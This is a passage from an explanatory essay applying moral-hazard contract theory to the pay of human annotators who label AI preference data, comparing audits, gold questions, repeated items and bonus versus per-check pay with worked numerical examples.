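> pass: 8.5 = λ + μ(1 − 0.5/0.9)
>
> fail: 3.5 = λ + μ(1 − 0.5/0.1)

They give λ = 8 and μ = 1.125. The bracket is 0.44 for a pass and −4 for a fail, because careless evaluators are a little over half as likely as careful ones to pass, but five times as likely to fail. A fail is therefore much stronger evidence of carelessness than a pass is of care, so pay falls about 13 dollars below the first-best wage after a fail and rises only 2 dollars above it after a pass.

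With two audits of the same batch, the cheapest contract pays 16.83 dollars for two matches, 13.95 for one and 18 cents for none. One mismatch reduces pay by less than 3 dollars because careful evaluators often have one, while two mismatches remove nearly all of it. The risk premium drops to 15 cents. A risk-neutral evaluator with a pay floor and no outside option should instead be paid only for a perfect score.

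### Why both constraints bind

Holmström argues that neither constraint's multiplier can be zero. If μ were zero, the right-hand side would be the same at every result, so pay would be flat and the evaluator would choose careless work. If λ were zero, the evaluator would get more than the outside option. The principal could then reduce the evaluator's utility by the same amount at every result. This would lower her bill without changing the advantage of care, so the original contract couldn't have been the cheapest.

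The second half of the argument fails if pay is already at its floor after some result, because the principal can't lower it further. It also assumes that the cost of effort is a separate term that doesn't depend on how rich the evaluator is. Stole (1993) points out in *Lectures on the Theory of Contracts* that without this assumption, leaving the evaluator extra money can make effort cheaper to induce, so the principal may choose to pay more than the evaluator would need to accept the contract.

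In the square-root example, λ is much larger than μ, so participation has the higher shadow price. A small improvement in the evaluator's outside option costs the principal 8 dollars per unit of utility, while a small increase in the required advantage of care costs her 1.125 dollars per unit. A unit of utility is worth about 8 dollars to someone paid 16, so these prices are about 1.00 and 0.14 dollars, respectively, per dollar's worth of utility. With a risk-neutral evaluator, a pay floor and a poor outside option, the corresponding prices were 0 and 2.25 dollars. The principal in the square-root example therefore loses most from competition for her evaluators. Making careful work easier relaxes both of her constraints and saves her 9.125 dollars per unit reduction in effort cost, at the margin.

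Risk aversion doesn't guarantee this ranking. Under the test with pass rates of 0.5 and 0.25, μ rises to 8 and the two prices are equal. The ranking also depends on the outside option. If that option is worth less than 1.25 units of utility, or about 1.56 dollars, the evaluator's utility after a fail would have to be negative, which is impossible when utility is √*w*. The principal then pays 6.25 dollars for a pass and nothing for a fail, the price of participation falls to zero, and the price of incentive compatibility rises to 11.25. Azevedo and Wolff (2025), in *Broad Validity of the First-Order Approach in Moral Hazard*, prove a similar result for agents with a pay floor and a continuous range of results. Under the usual simplified treatment of effort, an outside option below a certain level has no effect on the contract, and above that level λ rises steadily.

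Square-root utility of a single payment treats pay for the batch as the evaluator's whole income, which surely overstates the risk. Azevedo and Wolff's main example instead uses the logarithm of total wealth, starting from 50,000 dollars. With that utility, the 5-dollar bonus in the running example would require a risk premium of about two thousandths of a cent. If a month's effort worth 1,000 dollars depended on one such check, the premium would still be only about 6 dollars. People may dislike small gambles more than this calculation implies, and many annotators have far less than 50,000 dollars. Still, for ordinary piecework, the rent created by a pay floor is probably the larger cost.

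### Why pay follows the evidence when the principal already knows the effort

Pay depends on the likelihood ratio, *fH*(*x*)/*fL*(*x*), as if the principal were inferring from the result whether the evaluator had been careful. But she already knows the evaluator was careful, because the contract made care worthwhile. An evaluator who fails the check loses about 15 dollars even though both sides know the failure was bad luck.

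Holmström finds this surprising, but it makes sense given what the payments are for. The evaluator compares care with carelessness before starting work. A penalty for result *x* makes carelessness less attractive in proportion to *fL*(*x*), but a careful evaluator also incurs it with probability *fH*(*x*) and has to be compensated. The penalty should therefore go on a result that carelessness often produces and care seldom does, which is also the kind of result statisticians look for, though for a different reason.

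The arrangement works only if the contract binds the principal. Once the evaluator has finished a careful batch, but before anyone has checked it, both sides could gain by replacing the uncertain payment with a flat 16 dollars. The evaluator would be equally well off and the principal would save 56 cents, which they could share. But an evaluator who expects such an offer has no reason to take care. Stole therefore stresses that the principal must commit not to renegotiate, even when both parties would like to. A platform that regularly waives penalties for people it believes to be careful would have this problem.

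### When the evaluator can choose any level of effort

Real evaluators can also read half the items, or read all of them quickly. Incentive compatibility then involves a separate comparison with every other level of effort. The usual shortcut, known as the first-order approach, checks only that a tiny change from the intended effort brings the evaluator no gain. The condition for pay becomes

> 1/*u*′(*s*(*x*)) = λ + μ × *fa*(*x*)/*f*(*x*)

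where *f*(*x*) is the probability (or probability density) of *x* at the intended effort, and *fa*(*x*) is the rate at which it changes as effort rises. A result earns more if slightly greater effort would have made it proportionally more likely.

Holmström's 1979 paper illustrates this with a machine repairman. The machine runs for a random time *x* before it breaks, and the average of *x* equals the repairman's effort *a*. The repairman's utility is 2√*w* − *a*², where *w* is his pay. If effort were visible and the repairman's welfare counted half as much as the principal's, the best contract would pay a fixed 1/4 and require effort of 1. When effort is hidden, the best pay rule is (1/4 + *x*/2)². The repairman's average utility is then 1/2 + *a* − *a*², which is highest at *a* = 1/2, so he makes half the effort he would if it were visible. The shortcut is safe here because this utility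 curve has a single peak.

The shortcut isn't always safe. Under the earlier five-audit contract, a risk-neutral evaluator does better by reading all or none of the batch than by reading part of it. But a principal who relied on the shortcut would expect the evaluator to read 57% of the items, because that is the only point where small changes in effort bring no gain. That is the evaluator's worst choice, with an average loss of 41 cents.

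Mirrlees (1999) showed in *The Theory of Moral Hazard and Unobservable Behaviour* that the shortcut can give the wrong solution, and the 1979 paper acknowledged that it had not resolved whether the shortcut is valid. According to Stole, William Rogerson rigorously proved in 1985 that two conditions are enough to justify it. Better results must be stronger evidence of effort, and effort must have diminishing returns, meaning that each additional unit reduces the chance of falling short of any given standard by less than the one before. The five-audit test violates the second condition because each extra item read raises the chance of a perfect score by more than the last.

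Stole regards the conditions as very strong. For example, if the result is effort plus random noise, the second condition holds only if larger noise values are always more likely than smaller ones, which rules out the bell curve. In 1988, Ian Jewitt found alternative conditions that cover more distributions by also restricting the agent's utility. *Local Incentive Compatibility in Moral Hazard Problems* relates both sets of conditions to standard ways of ranking distributions and shows that a modified version of the approach can solve Mirrlees's counterexample.

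Earlier authors sought conditions under which the approach would work for every outside option. Azevedo and Wolff reach a more favourable conclusion by showing that, under fairly broad assumptions, it is valid whenever the outside option is good enough. When the outside option is very poor, the cheapest contract may pay nothing until the result is close to what full effort would produce, and the agent may do just as well by giving up almost entirely. A better outside option forces the principal to pay something after most results, so whether the agent gains from small reductions in effort becomes a better guide to whether it gains from large ones. In their main example, the approach fails when the outside option is worth minus 1,000 dollars but holds for every positive value they plot.

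The theorem assumes that results can be arbitrarily bad, but the number of items an annotator gets right can't fall below zero. The paper leaves open whether the theorem extends to such cases, although it worked well in most of the examples tried. For low-paid annotators with few alternatives, it seems wiser to check large deviations from the intended effort directly, especially the option of doing nothing.

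### Three cases in which hidden effort costs nothing

Holmström lists three cases in which the principal can do as well as if she saw the effort:

1. The result depends only on effort, with no luck involved. The principal pays the first-best wage if the result is what proper effort would produce, and nothing otherwise.
2. The agent is risk-neutral and can bear losses, as in the earlier contracts with fines.
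3. Some results are impossible under proper effort but possible under less. The principal pays a fixed wage and imposes a penalty only after those results.

In the third case, a careful agent never suffers the penalty and so needs no compensation for the risk. In Holmström's example, the result equals effort plus a random number between 0 and 1. If the principal wants effort of 5, an agent who complies always produces a result of at least 5, so a result of 4.8 proves that the agent did less.

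An annotation company could approximate this case with items that every attentive reader gets right. Suppose careful evaluators always pass such a check and careless ones pass half the time. In the square-root example, paying 16 dollars for a pass and 4 for a fail is enough to motivate care, and the company pays careful evaluators the first-best 16 dollars. The check has to catch a careless evaluator at least a quarter of the time, because otherwise even zero pay after a fail would not motivate care. It doesn't have to be perfect, since the risk premium is only about 4 cents if careful evaluators fail one time in a hundred.

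### Mirrlees's rare and severe punishments

Mirrlees proved that the principal can come as close as she likes to the first-best even when results follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, which seems to rule out the third case because any result is possible at any level of effort. She pays a fixed wage unless the result falls below a very low cutoff, and then she punishes the evaluator very severely.

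Suppose an evaluator's scores follow a bell curve, and careful work raises the average by one standard deviation but again lowers the evaluator's utility by 1 unit. The table shows how severe the punishment must be at different cutoffs.

| Cutoff, in standard deviations below the careful average | Chance of punishing a careful evaluator | Chance of punishing a careless one | Utility the punishment must remove | Average loss to a careful evaluator |
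|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 6 | 1 in 2 | 2.9 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 1 in 44 | 1 in 6 | 7.4 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 1 in 741 | 1 in 44 | 47 | 0.06 |
| 4 | 1 in 32,000 | 1 in 741 | 759 | 0.02 |

The principal has to raise the fixed wage to cover the average loss in the last column. As the cutoff falls, the punishment grows very large, but the chance that a careful evaluator suffers it shrinks faster, so the extra wage tends to zero. The scheme works because very low scores are very strong evidence of carelessness. With the cutoff at four standard deviations, a careless evaluator is about 43 times as likely as a careful one to fall below it.

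For any such scheme, the principal can find a slightly cheaper one with a lower cutoff, so no best contract exists. The same difficulty appears in the pay condition, which cannot hold at very low scores because its right-hand side becomes negative, while 1/*u*′ is positive at any level of pay.

The scheme requires unlimited punishments, which a lower bound on pay rules out. In the square-root example, an evaluator who is paid nothing has zero utility, so the punishment can remove only the utility of the fixed wage, a little over 4 units. That is enough for a cutoff about one and a half standard deviations below the careful average, but not for one two standard deviations below. Even with only three ordinary audits of a batch, the formula gives negative utility after three mismatches, but the principal can't pay less than zero.

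Holmström's 1979 paper therefore restricts pay to a range between a lower and an upper limit, which it justifies by the agent's and the principal's limited wealth. Azevedo and Wolff also need a lower limit, together with a finite utility at zero pay, to guarantee that a best contract exists. The lower limit, which creates a rent for a risk-neutral evaluator, thus also helps make the problem solvable when the evaluator is risk-averse.

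The scheme also depends heavily on the shape of the bell curve. Azevedo and Wolff consider a distribution with fatter tails, the Student *t*, under which extremely bad results provide almost no information about effort. This could easily be true of annotation scores. If corrupted files or faulty answer keys cause most of the extremely bad scores, careful and careless evaluators will get them about equally often, and severely punishing such scores would drive evaluators away without making them more careful.

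## What counts as evidence that an evaluator was careful?

A bad score caused by a corrupted file is not evidence of how careful the evaluator was. The informativeness principle generalizes this idea into a test of which signals a contract should use. As Holmström states it, an additional signal is valuable if and only if it provides information about the agent's action that the existing signal doesn't.

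The principle follows from the condition for the cheapest contract, under which pay after a result *x* depends on the ratio *fL*(*x*)/*fH*(*x*). If the principal also observes a second signal *y*, the ratio becomes *fL*(*x*, *y*)/*fH*(*x*, *y*). When this ratio varies with *y*, the cheapest contract must vary with *y* too. When it doesn't, the joint probability splits into two parts:

> *f*(*x*, *y* | effort) = *g*(*x* | effort) × *h*(*y* | *x*)

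Effort then affects *y* only through *x*, so making pay depend on *y* would only add randomness to it. Holmström's example is insurance against break-ins. If precautions affect only whether a break-in happens, and not how much damage it does, the policy should have a fixed deductible and cover the rest of the loss, however large. By the same logic, if care affects only whether a label is wrong, a mistake that turns out to be expensive should cost the annotator no more than a harmless one.

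Even a very noisy signal passes the test, because the principal can attach a small stake to it. Halving the stake halves the incentive it provides but cuts the added risk to a quarter, so some small stake is always worth having, even when the evaluator is risk-averse. Suppose that in the square-root example the platform also logs whether the evaluator spent two minutes on an item, which careful evaluators do 55% of the time and careless ones 45%. If the log is otherwise unrelated to the audit, the best use of it lowers the risk premium from 56 to 53 cents, a saving that may not cover the cost of keeping the log. Holmström says explicitly in his 1979 paper that the principle doesn't measure how valuable a signal is.

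Signals about luck can be worth more. Suppose careful evaluators always find the right answer and fail one audit in ten only because the answer key is wrong. If the company later corrects the key, careful evaluators always match it and guessers match it half the time, so the 56-cent premium disappears. Basing pay on the correction seems to conflict with the accounting rule that pay should depend only on what an employee controls, because the evaluator has no influence over the key. Holmström reads that rule as a call for the most informative measure available, including information that filters out bad luck.

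### Informative signals that are worth nothing

The principle matters only when there is an incentive problem, and there is none when the agent is risk-neutral and can bear losses, which is the case Harris and Raviv studied. A pay floor creates a subtler exception. Suppose the principal can decide whether to audit a second item after seeing the result of the first. The table compares the evaluator with square-root utility to a risk-neutral evaluator who has a pay floor of zero and no outside option.

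| When the principal audits a second item | Audits per careful batch | Risk premium, square-root evaluator | Average pay, risk-neutral evaluator with a floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 1.0 | 0.56 | 4.50 |
| Only after a mismatch | 1.1 | 0.16 | 4.50 |
| Only after a match | 1.9 | 0.44 | 2.89 |
| Always | 2.0 | 0.15 | 2.89 |

For the square-root evaluator, taking a second look only after a mismatch gives nearly the full benefit at little extra cost. Holmström's 1979 paper also discusses this common practice of investigating only when something has gone wrong. The practice is useless for the evaluator with a pay floor, because he already earns nothing after a mismatch and the principal can't respond to further bad news by paying him less. She should take the second look after a match, when there is a bonus to withhold.

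Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb (2014), in *The Informativeness Principle Under Limited Liability*, prove the general result. If the agent is risk-neutral and pay can't fall below zero, a signal has value only if it is informative about effort at the outcomes with the highest likelihood ratio, because the agent is paid only for those outcomes. The same holds in one of their examples with square-root utility, so the result comes from the floor on pay, not from risk neutrality. If the principal also can't pay out more than the work brings in, further information helps only at the cutoff between paying nothing and paying everything. In that case it makes sense to recheck borderline scores and leave very good and very bad ones alone.

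Good news about a manager can also be a reason to make pay harder to earn. *How Should Performance Signals Affect Contracts?*, by Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb (2021), studies managers who earn nothing unless output passes a threshold. Having few competitors suggests that a manager developed good products, but it also makes high output easier to achieve and so less impressive. The second effect can outweigh the first, in which case the threshold rises.

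Most proofs of the informativeness principle assume two levels of effort, or an agent who is tempted only to work slightly less. Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb (2019), in *The Informativeness Principle Without the First-Order Approach*, drop both assumptions. Suppose an annotator can read every item, skim, or guess while leaving each page open as long as a reader would. A time log distinguishes reading from skimming but not from guessing. If the annotator is mainly tempted to guess, the log is worthless, even though it helps detect skimming.

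Even a signal that is informative about every shortcut can be worthless. Suppose an evaluator is equally tempted to read only the first answer in each pair and to read only the second. A larger bonus for items where the second answer is correct might deter one shortcut and encourage the other by the same amount. Chaigneau and colleagues construct a numerical example of this sort, but it depends on exact symmetry. They prove that such a signal has value in all but a negligible set of cases, provided that hidden effort costs the principal something.

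Newer models give the agent much more freedom. In a 2024 model by Georgiadis, Ravid and Szentes, the agent chooses directly how likely each outcome is, at a cost. If the agent can adjust all the performance measures in this way, a measure is instead valuable if it improves the principal's inferences about the outcome she values. If she can pay for that outcome directly, additional measures add nothing. Evaluators probably do have some of this freedom. A bonus for minutes spent would lead them to leave tasks open in their browsers without working on them. Holmström recalls that after test scores began to matter for teachers in Atlanta, an investigation found 178 teachers and principals guilty of correcting students' answers. A buyer of preference labels can't pay for true quality directly, so she needs other measures, preferably ones that are hard to improve without improving the labels.

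### Ranking the checks

A principal can use the informativeness principle to decide whether to add a signal to the ones they already have. The principle doesn't determine which of two different checks is better, as Xia (2025) points out in *Comparisons of Experiments in Moral Hazard Problems*. Choosing between checks is the more practical problem for a company deciding whether to hire experts, repeat items or write an answer key.

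For preference labels, checks can be ranked by a single number, *k*, if annotators behave as Liu and colleagues assume and pass each check with probability (1 + *kη*)/2, where *η* is the share of items they read. Someone with a check for which *k* is 0.8 can imitate one for which *k* is 0.5 by replacing three results in eight with coin flips. According to Xia, Grossman and Hart showed that adding noise in this way never makes a contract cheaper when effort is a separate term in the agent's utility. So a check with a higher *k* is at least as good for every evaluator who meets both conditions, whatever their attitude to risk, and comparing checks only requires finding *k* for each.

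### Agreement with an expert

An expert can label some of the same items, and the company can count how often the annotator agrees. Suppose a share *p* of attentive annotators prefer the first answer to an item, and the expert prefers it with probability *pe*. An annotator who reads the item then agrees with the expert with probability *p* × *pe* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *pe*), and one who flips a coin agrees half the time. Averaged over items, the chance of agreement is

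> (1 + c̄*η*)/2, where c̄ is the average of (2*p* − 1)(2*pe* − 1)

This c̄ is unrelated to the cost of effort, *c*. When 95% of attentive people, experts included, prefer the same answer, c̄ is 0.81 and the check is about as good as the one in the running example. When they split 55 to 45, c̄ is only 0.01. Careful reading then raises the chance of agreement with the expert from 50% to 50.5%, so it takes a bonus of at least $400 to make $2 of effort worthwhile. That is ten times the bonus needed with an answer key, because the expert's label is also subject to chance.

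Agreement with an expert can even be evidence that an annotator was careless. If 70% of annotators prefer one of two answers and 80% of experts prefer the other, an annotator who reads the item agrees with an expert 38% of the time. An annotator who picks at random agrees 50% of the time, so a bonus for agreement on such items would reward guessing.

Liu and colleagues ask how many labels a company has to inspect to judge an annotator, for example to tell someone who reads every item from someone who reads 80% of them. They add the chance of passing the worse annotator to the chance of failing the better one and derive a lower limit on this total error. On three of the four preference datasets they examined, the company would have to inspect 100 to 500 labels per annotator to bring the limit down to a reasonable level. On the fourth, where most comparisons have a clear winner, it would have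 to inspect far fewer.

Close calls cause the difference. If attentive readers split 70 to 30 on an item, someone who reads every item picks the popular answer 70% of the time, and someone who reads 80% of the items and guesses on the rest picks it 66% of the time. Detecting a difference of 4 percentage points takes a lot of labels. The table shows how the number of labels grows if every item has the same split and the company accepts a total error of 10%. The middle column applies Liu and colleagues' limit, and the last column is a standard approximation for a test that counts agreements with an expert.

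| Split among attentive readers and experts | Least number of labels for any test | Labels for a test based on agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 95 to 5 | 28 | 190 |
| 70 to 30 | 430 | 10,000 |
| 55 to 45 | 8,000 | 2.7 million |

The limit applies even to a test that uses the exact share of people who prefer each answer. Actual experts don't know this share, so 100 to 500 is an optimistic range. Liu and colleagues consider an annotator who produces 1,000 labels a week. To assess the annotator weekly, an expert would have to redo a few hundred of those labels, so the company might as well have the experts do the annotation, and it would then need to check whether the experts were careful.

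These counts are for judging annotators, but motivating them can take far fewer audits. The contract in the running example uses five, which cannot reliably distinguish someone who reads everything from someone who reads 80% of the batch. Yet if effort rises in proportion to the items read, an evaluator under that contract ends up 11 cents ahead on average by reading everything and 27 cents behind by reading 80%. A company needs the larger samples to decide whom to keep, but it may not need them if it only wants to make care the evaluator's best choice. It does need items with a clear answer for that.

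### Agreement with one's own earlier label

Liu and colleagues propose a cheaper check, which is to show annotators some items twice and see whether the two labels match. Even careful people sometimes contradict themselves. The model assumes that with probability *δ* an attentive annotator's second label is no better than a coin flip, so the two labels match with probability 1 − *δ*/2. After careless work they match half the time. The overall chance of a match is

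> (1 + (1 − *δ*)*η*)/2

so *k* is 1 − *δ*. If careful annotators contradict themselves on one item in ten, *δ* is 0.2 and the check is exactly as informative as the one in the running example. The company needs no expert and no answer key, only some extra labels from the same person. Annotators with unusual tastes don't suffer either, since nobody compares them with anyone else. For two of the datasets, Liu and colleagues compared an upper limit on the error of this method with the lower limit for expert checks. The repeated items came out ahead for a wide range of sample sizes, especially on the dataset with the most close calls.

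That advantage depends on why people disagree. A 55-to-45 split may mean that 55% of annotators firmly prefer the first answer and 45% firmly prefer the second. Each annotator will then give the same label twice, and *δ* is close to zero. But the split may also mean that everyone finds the two answers about equally good and might choose differently on another day. Two labels from the same person then match only 50.5% of the time, and the repeated item is no more informative than the expert. Most likely both explanations apply, in proportions that vary from item to item. The model treats *δ* as small and unrelated to how close the comparison is, so it favors repeated items most on close comparisons, where that assumption is most doubtful.

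A more serious weakness is the assumption that careless annotators choose at random. An annotator who wants to save effort could click the first answer every time, which is easier and produces perfectly consistent labels. That annotator would pass every consistency check, while a careful one fails one in ten. So no bonus for consistency can make care worthwhile, and a larger bonus makes clicking the first answer even more attractive by comparison.

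The company can respond by swapping the two answers when it repeats an item. The person who always clicks the first answer then contradicts themselves every time. But someone who always picks the longer answer stays consistent, and comparing lengths takes only a second. Such a rule also does well on other checks. If it matches an answer key 65% of the time, the formula for the running example would give 37.5% as the share of items the annotator read, when they read none.

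Perfect consistency might look suspicious, since a careful annotator with a 90% chance of matching their earlier answer on each item would match on all 20 repeats only 12% of the time. But penalising it would punish some careful people with good memories, and an annotator following a quick rule could avoid the penalty by adding a few contradictions. Consistency on repeated items is therefore good evidence that an annotator isn't clicking at random, but poor evidence that they aren't using a quick rule. A company that uses repeated items also needs to compare answers with some outside standard.

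### Gold questions

A gold question provides that standard. The company knows the answer in advance and mixes the item in with the ordinary ones. If a share *p* of attentive people give the answer in the key, an annotator is right with probability

> (1 + (2*p* − 1)*η*)/2

so *k* is 2*p* − 1, or 0.8 in the running example. Compared with expert agreement, the expert's own uncertainty has dropped out of the formula, and the company can choose items with a high *p*.

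Liu, Cai and colleagues derive two criteria for choosing questions that test whether annotators are careful. The answer should be highly certain, because otherwise a wrong answer may only reflect unusual taste. The question should also look like the rest of the work, because annotators who can recognise it will take care over only that question.

Finding such questions by hand would be slow, so they use a reward model to estimate how likely people are to prefer each answer. The company runs the model over the unlabelled items, keeps those with estimates furthest from 50%, and can have people filter them. To test this, they compared a reward model's predictions with the existing labels in six preference datasets. In most of the datasets, the predictions matched the labels for more than 90% of the tenth of items with estimates furthest from 50%. Two other reward models showed similar trends.

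The test was somewhat easier than the real task. GPT-4 produced the labels in one dataset, so agreement there shows that two models agree with each other. Liu, Cai and colleagues also removed ties from one dataset and, from another, pairs in which both answers were safe or both were unsafe. A company selecting from raw data could not do this because it would have no labels. Still, such ambiguous pairs are less likely to be in the most certain tenth.

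A gold question can also be too easy. The formula above favours the most certain items because it assumes that annotators either read an item or flip a coin. Liu, Cai and colleagues also describe a model in which less attentive annotators make more mistakes on every item but still do better on obvious ones. In that model, an item that a fully attentive person gets right 99.99% of the time is still answered correctly 99% of the time by someone with half the attention. Such an item is useful for detecting people who aren't reading at all, but it identifies few of those who skim. The best items for detecting a small drop in attention in this model are those that attentive people get right about 92% of the time.

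Using the items a reward model is most certain about also favours annotators who get a chatbot to do the work. These items are easy for the reward model, so the chatbot will probably get them right too, and the company will learn little about whether a person read anything.

### An experiment with 90 annotators

Liu, Cai and colleagues tested their gold questions on Prolific, a website where researchers recruit paid participants. They asked 90 people to choose the safer answer in each of nine pairs, two of which were gold questions. Everyone received a base payment, and those who got both gold questions right also received a bonus of half that amount. The researchers explained in the instructions that the bonus depended on an attention check that looked similar to the other questions.

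For 45 participants, the gold questions were the two pairs the reward model was most certain about. The other 45 saw the same two pairs with an added line telling them which answer to select, a common attention check in surveys. The remaining seven pairs also had fairly clear answers, so accuracy on them was a reasonable measure of work quality.

| Type of gold question | Accuracy on the other seven pairs, both gold questions right | Accuracy on the other seven pairs, at least one gold question wrong | Gap |
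|---|---|---|---|
| Real gold questions | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Instructed questions | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

In both groups, people who passed did better work than those who didn't, so both types of question give some information about quality. The gap was 4.1 points larger with real gold questions, or less than a third of one question per person. This is thin evidence that real gold questions separate good work from bad more sharply. With 45 people in each group and seven questions each, a rough calculation suggests that luck alone would typically produce a difference of about 5 points.

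The sharper separation may also have little to do with care. A real gold question tests the same skill as the other pairs, so people who judge safety badly, or who disagree with the dataset about it, will tend to get both the gold question and the other pairs wrong however hard they try. An instructed question tests only whether they read the instruction. Real gold questions therefore help a company select good annotators, but a bonus meant to pay for effort would partly reward ability or agreement with the dataset if it were based on them.

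Liu, Cai and colleagues write that real gold questions seem to "exert a stronger influence on annotator behavior," but the experiment doesn't show this, because the gap between people who passed and people who failed can grow without anybody working harder. A test of whether gold questions raise effort would have to compare the average accuracy of everyone in each group. Ideally it would also include a third group whose pay didn't depend on the questions, because everybody in this experiment could earn the bonus.

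The results also count against the coin-flip model. People who missed a real gold question were still right on 81.1% of the other pairs. If those who passed read everything, the formula implies that those who missed one read about 74% of the items. It seems at least as likely that they read most items a little less carefully, or judged them a little less well.

### When annotators recognise the gold questions

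Gold questions work only as long as annotators can't tell which ones they are. Suppose evaluators in the running example recognise the audited question with probability *r*, read it carefully when they do, and guess on everything else. Their chance of passing rises from 0.5 to 0.5 + 0.4*r*. Ignoring the small effort of reading one item, the smallest bonus that still makes full care worthwhile is

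> 5 ÷ (1 − *r*) dollars

If evaluators recognise half the gold questions, the bonus needed doubles to 10 dollars and average pay rises from 4.50 to 9 dollars. If they recognise all of them, no bonus will work, because people who read only the gold questions collect it just as often as people who read everything.

Annotators can find gold questions by working together. A platform may reuse 20 of them across thousands of batches while sending each ordinary item to only a few people. Annotators who compare notes will then notice which questions keep coming up, and they can share a list with newcomers. Checco, Bates and Demartini described an attack scheme on gold questions in 2018. Liu, Cai and colleagues cite it as a reason not to rely on too few, and recommend a few tens of questions or up to a hundred, though their own experiment used only two per person.

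A company can also retire gold questions before they become familiar, and selecting them with a reward model makes replacements easy to find. But an annotator with a similar reward model can run the same selection and find the most certain items in a batch. Drawing gold questions at random from a larger pool of fairly certain items would make them harder to identify this way. It would lower *k* slightly, but the questions would look more like the rest of the work, and the company would catch more of the people who skim.

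## How much checking is enough, and should pay be a bonus or a rate?

A company with a pool of gold questions still has to decide how many to give each evaluator and how to turn the score into pay. It could pay a bonus for reaching a pass mark, which economists call a binary contract because there are only two possible payments. Or it could pay a rate, with the same amount for each check the evaluator passes, which is called a linear contract.

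To compare them, we define the principal's payoff as the value of the work minus what she pays for it. Her second-best payoff with *n* checks is lower than her first-best payoff because imperfect evidence makes her pay the evaluator extra for bearing risk and settle for less care than she would like. With a risk-averse evaluator, this gap shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, at a speed that depends on the form of pay and on whether the evaluator can choose intermediate levels of care.

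### Careful or careless, with nothing in between

Frick, Iijima and Ishii (2023), in *Monitoring with Rich Data*, study a risk-averse agent who chooses from a finite list of effort levels. They prove that a well-chosen bonus closes the gap exponentially, so once *n* is large, each further check removes roughly the same percentage of the remaining gap. No contract, however complicated, closes it at a faster rate, and linear contracts close it much more slowly.

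As a test case, suppose the principal audits ten items from the evaluator with square-root utility, with the usual pass rates of 0.9 and 0.5 on each.

| Matches needed for the bonus | Careful evaluator passes | Careless evaluator passes | Risk premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | 74% | 1% | 37 cents |
| 8 of 10 | 93% | 5% | 9 cents |
| 7 of 10 | 98.7% | 17% | 2 cents |
| 6 of 10 | 99.8% | 38% | 0.4 cents |
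| 5 of 10 | 99.99% | 62% | 0.1 cents |

The pass mark that costs the principal least is one that guessers reach more than half the time. The contract makes everybody careful, so she only has to compensate careful people for the risk of failing through bad luck. The chance that a guesser would pass raises her costs only indirectly, because she has to widen the difference between the two payments to keep care worthwhile. At a pass mark of 4, she would have to widen it so far that pay after a fail would be below zero.

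A rate per match would need a premium of about 4 cents here. With 20 audits, the rate needs a premium of about 2 cents, and the best bonus needs a premium of about a ten-thousandth of a cent.

Frick and colleagues show that leniency is right in general when data are plentiful. They also cite a survey of firms that pay bonuses, in which the most common practice was to give one to at least three quarters of the workers. The speed of convergence depends on a single number, the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the effort the principal wants and whichever lower-effort alternative is hardest to detect. It measures how easily repeated checks can distinguish the two. The principal can therefore rank checks for large *n* without knowing the evaluator's attitude to risk.

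But suppose the evaluator can read any share of the batch, with effort proportional to that share. Under the 5-of-10 bonus, the evaluator does best by reading about 44% of the items, which still earns the bonus 93% of the time. To get everything read, the principal has to raise the pass mark to 8 and pay a premium of about 14 cents. The rate is now the cheaper contract, because the principal only has to raise it slightly, to 2 dollars a match, and pay a premium of about 6 cents.

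### Any amount of care

Liu and colleagues prove that this reversal is general when effort is continuous, a case that Frick and colleagues had left open. Their result uses the Fisher information of a check, *I*, which measures how sharply the probabilities of its results respond to a small change in effort. For checks with their pass probability of (1 + *kη*)/2, where *η* is again the share of items read, it is

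> *I* = *k*² ÷ (1 − *k*²*η*²)

evaluated at the first-best *η*. As *n* grows, the gap shrinks in proportion to

> 1/(*I n*) for the best linear contract
>
> 1/√(*I n* log *n*) for the best binary contract

They also prove that no contract of any kind can improve on the order of 1/(*I n*).

Take *k* = 0.8 and a first-best *η* of 0.9. Then *I* is 0.64 ÷ (1 − 0.5184), or about 1.33.

| | 100 checks | 400 checks | Reduction |
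|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, 1/(*I n*) | 0.0075 | 0.0019 | 4-fold |
| Binary, 1/√(*I n* log *n*) | 0.040 | 0.018 | 2.3-fold |

For a 4-fold reduction with a bonus, the company would need about 1,060 checks instead of 400.

These figures aren't dollar amounts, because the theorems leave out constants that depend on how much the evaluator dislikes risk and effort. Those constants can differ between the two contracts, so the table shows how fast each gap shrinks but not which contract is better at 100 checks. That has to be worked out for a specific case. If the square-root evaluator's effort is again proportional to the share read, and the principal wants 90% of the items read, the risk premium under a rate is about 0.75 cents with 100 checks and 0.19 cents with 400. Under a bonus, it is about 4 cents with 100 checks and a little under 2 cents with 400.

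### Why the bonus does worse

With 100 checks, the best bonus contract in this case pays 15.51 dollars for 80 or more matches and 8.39 dollars for fewer. An evaluator who reads 90% of the items expects 86 matches. The proof by Liu and colleagues has four steps, which this contract can illustrate.

1. The gap is roughly proportional to the variance of pay, because a risk-averse evaluator needs compensation for it. With a bonus, the variance depends mainly on how often an evaluator who does what the principal wants still misses the pass mark.
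2. Reading a little more raises the chance of the bonus only if the score is likely to be close to the pass mark. Plotted against effort, the marginal incentive is therefore a bell curve. It peaks at about 75% reading, where the expected score is 80 and a little more reading is worth about four times its cost. At 90% it is worth exactly its cost, and at 100% about a twenty-fifth of it.
3. Somebody who reads everything thus gains by cutting back towards the pass mark, and stops at 90%. With more checks the bell curve gets narrower, so the evaluator can safely stop closer to the mark. The distance shrinks in proportion to √(log *n*/*n*).
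4. Random variation in the score shrinks almost as fast as this distance. Measured in standard deviations, the evaluator's safety margin grows only from about 1.7 to about 2.2 when the checks go from 100 to 400, and the chance of missing the bonus falls only from about 3.7% to 1.5%.

With 400 checks, the principal has to raise the pass mark from 80%, or 320 checks, to 329 to keep the evaluator reading 90%, because no evaluator would keep reading that much at the lower mark. An evaluator who did would have a chance of well under one in a thousand of missing the lower mark, but raising it cancels most of what the extra checks gained.

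A rate sets no pass mark for the evaluator to drift towards. The principal could pay 19.5 cents for each check passed, out of 100, and subtract a fixed $1.56 from the total. The evaluator's incentive to read one more item is then nearly the same at every level of effort, and ordinary bad luck costs the evaluator about 70 cents, compared with $7 under a bonus.

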